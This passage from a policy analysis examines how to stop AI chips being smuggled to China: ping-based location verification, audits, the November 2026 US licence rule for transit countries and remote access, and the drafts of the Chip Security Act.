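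Breakdowns are spread across many owners, whereas a smuggling operation makes thousands of chips from the same buyer disappear. Inspectors could therefore ignore a buyer missing 0.5% of its chips and visit one missing 10%. An owner whose chips had broken could show them to the inspector. A patient smuggler could still hide within the normal failure rate, but at 0.5% a year, he would need to own a million chips to divert 5,000 in a year.

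Each resale makes it harder to know who is responsible for a chip that doesn't respond to location checks. CSET recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise, an owner could say he had sold the chips to someone else, and there would be no record to trace them further.

In the Super Micro case, the chips that Company-1 allegedly sent on to China would probably never have replied from Thailand. If such a rule had required buyers to connect new chips within 60 days, the first large orders would have raised an alarm two months after delivery. Those servers would probably have been in China by then, but Company-1's orders continued over 2024 and 2025, and an alarm in 2024 could have stopped the later ones.

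The replicas that the defendants allegedly put out for inspectors would not have helped them either, because a dummy server has no key and can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors also use this test on site, by checking serial numbers first and then electronically verifying the identity of some of the chips.

This assumes that the chips had the right firmware, but the owners of the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China won't install an update that reveals where the chips are. The gap would shrink fairly quickly as new chips were sold. If the compute sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5 times a year, chips sold after the rule took effect would make up about 60% of all AI compute after one year and 84% after two.

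### Satellites, audits and owners' declarations

Satellite positioning is an alternative, but the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and people can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Europe's Galileo satellites now send authenticated signals that are much harder to fake. A data centre could receive them through a rooftop antenna, which might be useful near the Chinese border, where delays are least conclusive. However, an authentic signal shows where the antenna is, and the regulator would still need to know that the chip was connected to it and nearby.

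On-site audits can check chips that pings cannot reach, such as those that are switched off or in a data centre with no internet connection. But audits cost far more per chip and show only where a chip was that day, while a landmark can repeat its check every few hours.

The cheapest option is to let owners declare where their chips are. This is reasonable for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres and has a lot to lose by lying, but it would do almost nothing to stop a front company, which has already lied about being the end user. CSET found that the inventory software companies use to track their equipment is less robust than pings.

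Avellar and Grunewald and CSET have each compared a range of methods:

| Method | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald | Good enough according to CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Pings | High | Yes |
| On-site inspections | High | Yes |
| Posting randomly chosen chips to an inspector | High | No |
| Live video inspections | Medium | No |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not assessed |
| Satellite positioning | Not assessed | No |

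Avellar and Grunewald agree with Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, about pings and physical inspections, but they rate posting chips more highly than he does. Under that scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that every method except pings and physical inspections falls short on security. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with a copied serial number. An embassy with the right equipment could catch this by having the chip produce a digital signature, so their higher rating seems fair if the embassies have that equipment, but most currently don't.

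None of these methods works on a shipment in transit. US authorities have secretly put trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. This works for a handful of suspicious shipments, but smugglers who know about the trackers can look for them when they repack the servers.

### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

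*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) said that it was not possible to know where a chip was after export, and listed verifying its location as an open research question. Since then, researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the ping method on Nvidia's H100. The demonstration shows that an existing chip can identify itself to a landmark and that the delay gives a rough distance, but not how often the system would raise false alarms across a million chips or how well it would resist an attack.

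Companies already use similar methods for other purposes. Google tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Some firms use pings to check that customers' data stays in a given country, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. These precedents are only partly reassuring, because Google controls the buildings, the networks and the chips, and so does not have to worry that the chips' owner is trying to deceive it.

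In May 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. By December 2025, the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have better features for proving their identity than the older Hopper and Ampere chips, and was looking at options for those older chips.

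The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly helps data centre operators monitor the health and performance of their chips. Nvidia says that it is optional, that it only reads data, and that it can't switch chips off, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

Optional software is nearly useless against smuggling because smugglers won't install it. An honest customer could use it to reassure a supplier, and a supplier could make it a condition of sale. It matters more as evidence that the largest maker of AI chips can estimate their location from reply times without redesigning them.

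Nvidia has a separate service that checks whether a chip is genuine and running approved firmware, but *5G CATS* (2026) notes that this service does not show where the chip is. A location check must both verify the chip's identity and measure its distance from a landmark, because the distance is meaningless without knowing which chip replied.

*5G CATS* also proposes an alternative that uses mobile phone networks and adds a special chip to the hardware. The added chip could act against a device that fails the check, whereas a landmark can only report the failure. That would make the system harder to ignore, but it would not help with chips already on the market, and it would upset many who already object to tracking.

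### What would it cost?

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Spread over a million exported chips, the running cost would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, and each chip sells for about $31,000. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

The number of landmarks is one of the larger uncertainties. CSET estimates that a worldwide network would need 39 to 500. At the top of both ranges, $12.5 million would provide $25,000 a year for each of 500 landmarks, which seems plausible because operators can rent space on existing servers. Neither of Avellar and Grunewald's figures includes the time chip owners would spend adjusting their firewalls, or the officials who would have to follow up when chips stopped responding. Those officials could easily cost more than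 the landmarks. The Commerce Department has budgeted nearly $485,000 per person for new enforcement staff, so 26 of them would cost about $12.5 million.

CSET also compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But the scenarios all come from one model, so they aren't independent evidence, and the model has no data from a real ping system to draw on. BIS would still need inspectors, whom CSET wants to investigate the leads that pings produce.

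Estimates of how long it would take have also shortened. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald included it among methods that could be ready in about one year. About one year is believable for a system that covers new chips and catches careless smugglers, but one that could resist a well-funded government would probably take longer, since it might need new hardware.

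### Would tracking make chips less secure?

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where their chips are. Critics say the requirement would give hackers new ways to attack chips that American companies and the US military also use.

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, identifies two weak points in location checks. One is the trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that keeps data safe even from the server's owner and holds the keys a location check would use. R Street argues that giving this environment a new route to the network would defeat its purpose. The other is the landmark network, which attackers could overload with traffic or mislead by interfering with the delays it measures.

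R Street is right to worry about firmware flaws. A flaw in firmware that runs on millions of chips could expose a lot of sensitive data, and the people who write the firmware will make mistakes. But the claim that any new route would defeat the purpose of the protected area goes too far. The protected area already signs statements for outsiders so that customers can check that a rented chip is genuine. A location check requires it to sign one more random number, which the server's ordinary processor can deliver. The landmark does not need to see any of the customer's data.

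R Street also complains that CSET chose to put the check in firmware only because it was the least bad of three options. Ordinary software is cheaper but less secure, and new hardware is more secure but can't help with chips that customers already have. The description is fair, but the objection is weak because most engineering decisions involve tradeoffs like these.

An attack on the landmarks would be less harmful than an attack on the chips. If hackers disabled the landmarks for a day, BIS would get no new readings that day, but the chips would keep working. Distorting a landmark's readings would be more useful to a smuggler, but interfering with the network can usually only make a chip seem farther away.

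The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in it a year later, and hardly anyone adopted it. The comparison is a useful warning about official promises that a system is secure. But a location check, unlike Clipper, doesn't need to give the government access to private communications. The failure its designers should expect is that it reveals where some chips are.

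That information is also sensitive, because a central database of AI chips would show where the world's most important data centres are, and foreign intelligence agencies would want it. It would be sensible for the database to record only that a chip is in a permitted country, not an estimated address. The owner could also leave chips at military and other secret sites out of the system and arrange audits instead. According to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, audits would be allowed for data centres without an internet connection.

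The hardest question is what to do about a chip that fails the check. Slowing it down or disabling it would make smuggling much less attractive, because a chip in Shenzhen would be worth little if it stopped working after a month without a successful check. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests this as a later step, once the system has proved accurate and secure. But critics fear such a kill switch. A hacker who took over the landmarks could shut down computers in hospitals and banks as well as those of smugglers, and an ordinary network failure might do the same by accident.

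Supporters of the bill say it does not require a mechanism for turning chips off, and the July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* says so explicitly. That answers the objection to the bill, but not the worry about what might come after it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, plans to propose that advanced chips need a licence to operate. A system that only reports locations is much safer than one that can turn chips off, and the case for it is stronger if governments can credibly promise to stop there.

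### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Nvidia's customers might not want a chip that reports to a server under American control. China's cybersecurity regulator already summoned Nvidia for questioning about possible backdoors after American politicians called for location checks. Nvidia strongly denies that its chips contain backdoors.

China's reaction should count for little in this debate, because its government was already limiting imports of Nvidia chips in 2026 and the buyers who most want to avoid location checks are the smugglers' customers. The opinions of cloud companies in Malaysia, the Gulf states and Europe matter more. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that security and privacy concerns could lead such countries to buy from other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

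Customers who dislike location verification would struggle to find another supplier at the moment. Nvidia may add about 26 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, which cannot meet demand in China, let alone replace Nvidia elsewhere. If Chinese production grows, verification that customers tolerate today could cost American companies sales in a few years.

The Center also says that the checks would need extra components and power, which would slow the chips down. This may be true of hardware changes, but it seems implausible for the ping method, which uses features the chips already have and involves a few dozen small messages at a time.

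The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks could increase exports, because BIS would have less reason to restrict sales to Malaysia if it could see that chips were staying there. The argument is reasonable, but buyers have no guarantee that they would get anything in return for accepting the checks. A promise of easier licences would probably do more to persuade them than assurances about privacy.

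### Is the technology "potentially infeasible"?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

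Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, and he is recalling private conversations. But his account fits Nvidia's public behaviour. The company had already built software that uses reply times to estimate which country a chip is in, so its engineers probably thought this was possible.

The association's statement and Foster's account also conflict less than they seem to. A system that locates the chips of cooperative owners is clearly feasible. The association can still accurately call such a system "untested" if it means that nobody has run one across many countries while smugglers tried to evade it. "Infeasible" is much harder to defend, given the H100 prototype and Nvidia's product.

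Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the system is for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that delays are often unreliable for pinpointing a location, and that knowing a chip is in Singapore doesn't reveal whether Google or a Chinese shell company is using it. Both points are correct. A location check wouldn't give an investigator a street address, and it would do nothing about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

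But export enforcement needs much less than that. Tim Fist, then at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would separate the chips that almost certainly haven't been smuggled from those that deserve a closer look. If 95% of a million exported chips replied quickly from the right country, investigators could concentrate on the other 50,000, and on the few buyers with an unusual number of them.

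A trial would settle more of this than further debate. BIS could ask a few large cloud companies in Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan to run the checks for six months on chips whose location is not in doubt. Any failures would be false alarms, and their number would determine how many investigators the system needs. BIS could also pay security experts to try to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. This would show whether the system could catch only careless smugglers or also those like the ones who allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers.

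## Do licences for sales to transit countries prevent diversion?

Licences probably make it harder for a front company to buy thousands of chips from an established seller. They do much less to stop smugglers who lie about what a shipment contains or who buy through a country where no licence is needed. There is little experience to judge by, because the United States never enforced the worldwide licensing system it designed in January 2025, and the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect only on November 19, 2026.

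### Checking before the sale or after it

When a sale needs a licence, the seller has to tell BIS who the buyer is and what the chips are for before anything ships. Officials can ask for more evidence, attach conditions or refuse. Without a licence requirement, the seller makes its own checks and ships the servers, and investigators later try to find any that were diverted. Until November 2026, the US relied on investigators to catch diversion through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where most of the known routes run.

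If sales to Malaysia require a licence, a seller that ships chips there without one has broken the rules, wherever the chips end up. BIS then does not have to show that the chips went to China, using evidence from countries where its officers cannot enter a data centre without permission.

Much of the burden of licensing falls on honest buyers because they far outnumber smugglers. Suppose BIS receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them for sales to front companies, and reviewers recognise half the fronts but also refuse 5% of the honest buyers by mistake. They would turn away 25 fronts and about 48 honest companies. That might be worthwhile if some of the fronts wanted as much as Company-1, the Bangkok firm in the Super Micro case, but not if each wanted a single server.

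### The AI Diffusion Rule and what followed

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule, which BIS published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with few limits for close allies and a restricted allocation for most other countries. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. To reduce paperwork, BIS added licence exceptions and expanded a scheme for approving trusted data centres in advance. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

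That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. An August 2026 Tom's Hardware headline, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that industry might see as soon as September.

From November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was in another country, such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

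BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) says that the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies predates the AI Diffusion Rule and still applies. Legitimate data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

Whether there had ever been a loophole is disputed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, suggests that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms abroad buy Blackwell chips without licences, but notes that Trump officials disagreed about it. Lawyers regarded the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

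The lawyers seem to be right about the law. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) already set a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies, including those outside China, so BIS still thought sales to them needed licences. Any gap was also closer to 12 months than 18, since BIS announced its non-enforcement policy only in May 2025. But a seller could have misread that policy in good faith, which would make sales from that year harder to prosecute.

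### Licences for five more countries

The new rule appeared on November 16, 2026, a few days after Jensen Huang temporarily resigned from Nvidia over his connection to Megaspeed. BIS enforces the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a BIS press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The rule is "interim final", meaning that it is in force while the public comments on it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

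Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, now needs a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries that the US already treated as risky. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

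Companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt from the five-country requirement if whoever ships the chips to them files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Johor, but a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for BIS to approve each sale.

### Licences for serving Chinese customers

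The rule's other main control covers remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore generally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider these applications case by case. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the rule does not quite reverse the view that remote access is not an export, because it controls the chips themselves.

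"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 95 servers, which would use roughly a megawatt of electricity before cooling. The limit is low for a data centre, but DeepSeek could have trained its V3 model on 760 H800s, which are as fast as H100s at this arithmetic, in about five months instead of two.

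A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting a little from many data centres. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a single system, together. Unconnected sites could each stay under the limit, and would be good enough for running finished models but poor for training them. But splitting could not replace much of what Chinese companies have been renting, because matching ChinaTalk's median estimate of remote access, about a million H100e, would take more than 1,300 separate sites.

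Morrison Foerster points to two provisions that block easier ways around the rule. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, and their use exceeds the limit, that change requires a licence. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into a foreign-made server where they make up a small part of its value.

Data centres already above the limit when the rule came out must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after it took effect, if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but a weak one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants or a front company that expects to close.

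Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social media site, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can also train a language model. A company could rent 5,000 of them for recommendations and use half for something else, and an inspector who counted servers would see no difference. This exemption will be hard to police unless operators have to keep records of the work their chips do.

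The control also does not cover data centres inside the United States, since a sale from one American company to another is not an export. *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. That compute would at least be within reach of American courts and inspectors.

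### How the transit countries responded

Malaysia's first reaction was cooperative. On November 18 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari also wanted to know how the licences would work and what the rule meant for operators that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements.

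The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was less accommodating. On December 1 he accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). The rule does nearly the opposite, because American firms are the ones it exempts. Five days later, Anwar told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the rule, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

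Malaysia cannot stop the US from requiring a licence, but it can decide how hard to look for smugglers. Since July 2025 it has required its own permit for chips leaving the country, in addition to the US licence for chips entering it, so a smuggler who uses Malaysia now has to deceive two governments. Enforcement of the Malaysian rule has included the seizure of 72 mislabelled servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. On November 13, the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips, and whether they had done so legally.

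Singapore has relied more on its ordinary criminal law, as in the fraud charges it brought against three men in February 2025. Its ministries responded to the rule by defending the country's reputation and said they were working with US officials to explore "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They did not say what that would involve. If it meant approving reliable companies in advance, it would resemble part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

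Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI requested. They found unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there but does not show where the chips went.

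The rule gives these governments a reason to do more to stop evasion. The US says it will watch for countries that tolerate it, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in its export control system. These threats can backfire, because inspectors depend on the same governments to let them into buildings.

### Would licences have stopped the known schemes?

The strongest evidence for licensing is that the largest alleged schemes used established sellers. With a licence requirement, Super Micro would have needed approval before sending $2.5 billion of servers to Company-1. The application might have contained the same false records that allegedly deceived Super Micro's compliance staff, but BIS would have seen the total size of the orders and could have asked how Company-1 would power so many servers.

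BIS can also compare applications from different sellers, which the sellers cannot easily do themselves. For example, no single seller would have known how much Megaspeed was buying in total.

A front company with a real data centre could still get a licence for more chips than it meant to install. A licence helps prevent diversion of the extra chips only if BIS attaches conditions, such as short-notice inspections, and enforces them.

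Licence requirements for transit countries would have done little to stop Hao Global, a Texas shell company that shipped mislabelled chips abroad. Sending the chips to China already required a licence, and the company's owner did not get one. An exporter who mislabels shipments can evade a licence requirement for Malaysia too.

The exemption for American companies could help such a smuggler. On paper, a shell company in Texas with a Texan owner is headquartered in the United States. It could claim to be equipping its own site in Malaysia, and a seller could ship the servers there without a licence. The seller would have to report the shipment, so BIS could notice if it read the reports promptly. Limiting the exemption to companies that BIS has approved in advance would close this route with little burden on large cloud companies.

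### Would the trade move elsewhere?

Requiring licences for sales to transit countries would probably prevent some diversion. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, advanced chips needed licences for many countries, but not for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where most of the alleged diversion took place. This is consistent with smugglers avoiding licence requirements, but they may instead have chosen these countries because their large data centre industries provide good cover.

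Japan, which is not among the five countries, is one possible destination. Liaw allegedly tried to place one of Shao's orders through a company there. The commerce secretary could add Japan to the list, but requiring licences for a close ally with a large computer industry would be much more disruptive than requiring them for Thailand.

Smugglers could also ship directly from the United States. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are already the largest source of smuggled chips, though their public evidence is mainly about Asia. They find that the servers China recorded importing from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. This supports including those two countries in the rule and fits the gap in Malaysian trade records.

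Smugglers who move to a new transit country need new front companies, new freight agents and a new explanation for why a small firm wants so many servers. Few countries have enough data centres to make an order for 10,000 servers look normal. Requiring licences for sales to the largest hubs could therefore reduce smuggling even if some of it moved elsewhere.

The control on remote access, however, may increase smuggling. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train more of their models in China and keep running them abroad. That would require more chips in China, where smuggled Nvidia chips are among the best available for training. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are also reportedly trying to sell their chips. Selling them within Malaysia now requires a licence, but an operator in a hurry may not check the buyer carefully.

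### Can the reviewers keep up?

The number of applications should be manageable in the long run. If the five countries have 200 data centres owned by non-American companies, and each buys chips four times a year, BIS would receive 800 applications a year. At five working days each, these would occupy about 18 reviewers. BIS would also need officers to visit the sites, and it has had very few in the region.

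The first few months will be harder. Buyers in all five countries are applying for the first time, and data centres with Chinese customers must have a licence, not just a pending application, by February 17. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for better guidance and support. BIS will approve some front companies if it rushes its reviews, but if it is slow, the requirement will work like a temporary ban.

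The rule already seems to be working that way. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

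If those reports are accurate, very few new chips are reaching Southeast Asia through official channels, so very few can be diverted from there. But a halt in trade is weak evidence of how well licensing works. The first real evidence will come after BIS starts approving large orders and someone checks a year later whether the servers are still there.

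## What would the chip security bills require?

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to China. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. That version would have required location verification within 180 days. His June 2026 version would also let the commerce secretary accept audits or a company's own declarations, and decide whether anyone has to report a chip that fails a check.

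Congressional leaders have agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, but the final text had not appeared by December 4, 2026. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report smugglers.

### Which chips and which checks

The Chip Security Act has sponsors in both parties. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads it in the Senate, and Huizenga leads it in the House with Foster, a Democrat, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The latest detailed text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered as an addition to the House defence bill.

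The amendment covers products in the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, plus anything "functionally equivalent". It excludes ordinary processors, network switch chips and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming card would therefore be exempt even if a buyer could run AI models on it.

Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism" when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The amendment lists four kinds:

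- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations, in which a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation the secretary considers reliable confirms that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location checks
- any other method that the secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

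A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the secretary names. The mechanism would not have to detect a buyer secretly moving servers from Malaysia to Thailand, even though that would be diversion in the usual sense.

The act would require only one mechanism, and as Rehman points out, the Commerce Department would choose which. That choice would affect how well the act works more than anything else in the text. In the Super Micro case, for example, the replicas might have passed an audit, but they could not have responded to a ping.

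The secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. This is sensible, because pings work poorly close to China.

An American company that relies on attestations must keep secure control of its chips, including during repair and disposal. Otherwise, it could write off working chips as broken and sell them. As written, however, the conditions apply only to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. The amendment sets no test for a foreign company that the secretary considers reliable, so BIS would have to write one.

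Resale within a foreign country would trigger the requirement, so it should also cover chips that left the United States before the rule took effect, once their owner sells them. But the act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the supplier in North Carolina could still have sold unprotected chips to Hao Global in Texas. A company that then shipped the chips abroad under false labels would not have added a security mechanism first. Nvidia could avoid this problem by putting the same firmware in every chip it makes, but the act could not force it to.

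The amendment says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. But it doesn't ban the secretary from requiring them, and another clause preserves whatever powers the secretary already has under other laws.

### Who would have to report a missing chip?

The 2025 drafts would have required anyone with an export licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly about "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with. A seller who never checked would have had nothing to report. The duty also may not have applied to sellers on the best-known smuggling routes, because most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence until November 2026.

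The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 had a much better trigger. It required the secretary to write a rule under which BIS would be notified whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, including when the mechanism sent no signal. The rule would first allow a reasonable time for repairs.

The June amendment keeps this clause but changes the March text's "includes" to "may include", which makes the reporting requirement optional. This looks like the most damaging change in the June text, because the secretary could require location checks without requiring anyone to tell BIS which chips had failed them. If chipmakers ran the checks, the list of missing chips might stay with the companies that had sold them.

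The commerce secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and end user, and demand the necessary details from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or exports the chips. The 2025 drafts would have let the secretary demand these details only from companies with a licence or other authorisation.

But the record is optional in the 2025 drafts and in both 2026 versions. Rehman wants it made compulsory, partly because countries could later use it to verify compliance with an AI treaty. More immediately, the record would give inspectors the independent list they need for random sampling.

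### What the Commerce Department would have to study

Under the June amendment, the department would start an assessment on the day the act became law. It would compare possible mechanisms, analyse their costs and recommend a set that is effective and technically feasible. It would have to consult chip companies, security experts and academics. The dates below assume that the act becomes law on January 1, 2027.

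| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the recommended mechanisms | 210 days | July 30, 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 28, 2027 |
| Final rule, and chips need a mechanism | One year | January 1, 2028 |
| First assessment of better mechanisms | Two years | January 1, 2029 |
| Rule requiring better mechanisms, if the secretary wants one | Two years after that assessment | January 1, 2031 |

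On the same assumption, the May 2025 version would have required location verification by June 30, 2027, a month before the first report is due under the June 2026 version.

The later assessment, which the department would repeat annually for three years, has to estimate what it would cost smugglers to defeat the mechanisms at scale. A smuggler who buys a chip for about $31,000 and sells it for about $42,000 has about $11,000 to cover his other costs and his profit. He would pay $100 per chip to defeat a location check, but if it cost $15,000 he would lose money on every chip. The department should make this estimate before it chooses the first mechanisms, but the amendment doesn't require it until a year after they take effect.

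The proposed regulations would also have to explain how the checks can work in countries with strict data privacy laws. This requirement partly addresses foreign customers' worries about sending information to a server under American control.

### How the act changed

| | May 2025 | Summer 2025 drafts | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a report |
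| What it must check | Location | Location | Diversion to a destination of concern | Diversion to a destination of concern |
| Reporting to BIS | Credible information of diversion or tampering | Credible information of diversion or tampering | Any failure to confirm | Optional |
| Better mechanisms later | Required if appropriate | Required if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the May text's deadline for the first requirement to one year. Rehman, who compares only the May and March versions, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That may be right, but the one-year deadline was already in the draft eight months before the committee voted.

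A smaller edit in July probably mattered more. The May text required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms, while the July draft required them to be "secured by" mechanisms, which could now include audits and owners' certifications. An auditor's visit to a data centre could therefore count as securing a chip, even if nothing inside the chip changed. The new wording let the department start with existing chips and methods, but no longer guaranteed that every chip would have a technical check.

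The July draft also removed two topics from the department's study list. The first was how to alter illegally acquired chips, which could have led to a kill switch. Removing it made the act easier for industry to accept. The second was how to verify what work a chip is doing. Its removal was unfortunate, because BIS needs such a method to police the exemption for recommender systems in its November 2026 rule.

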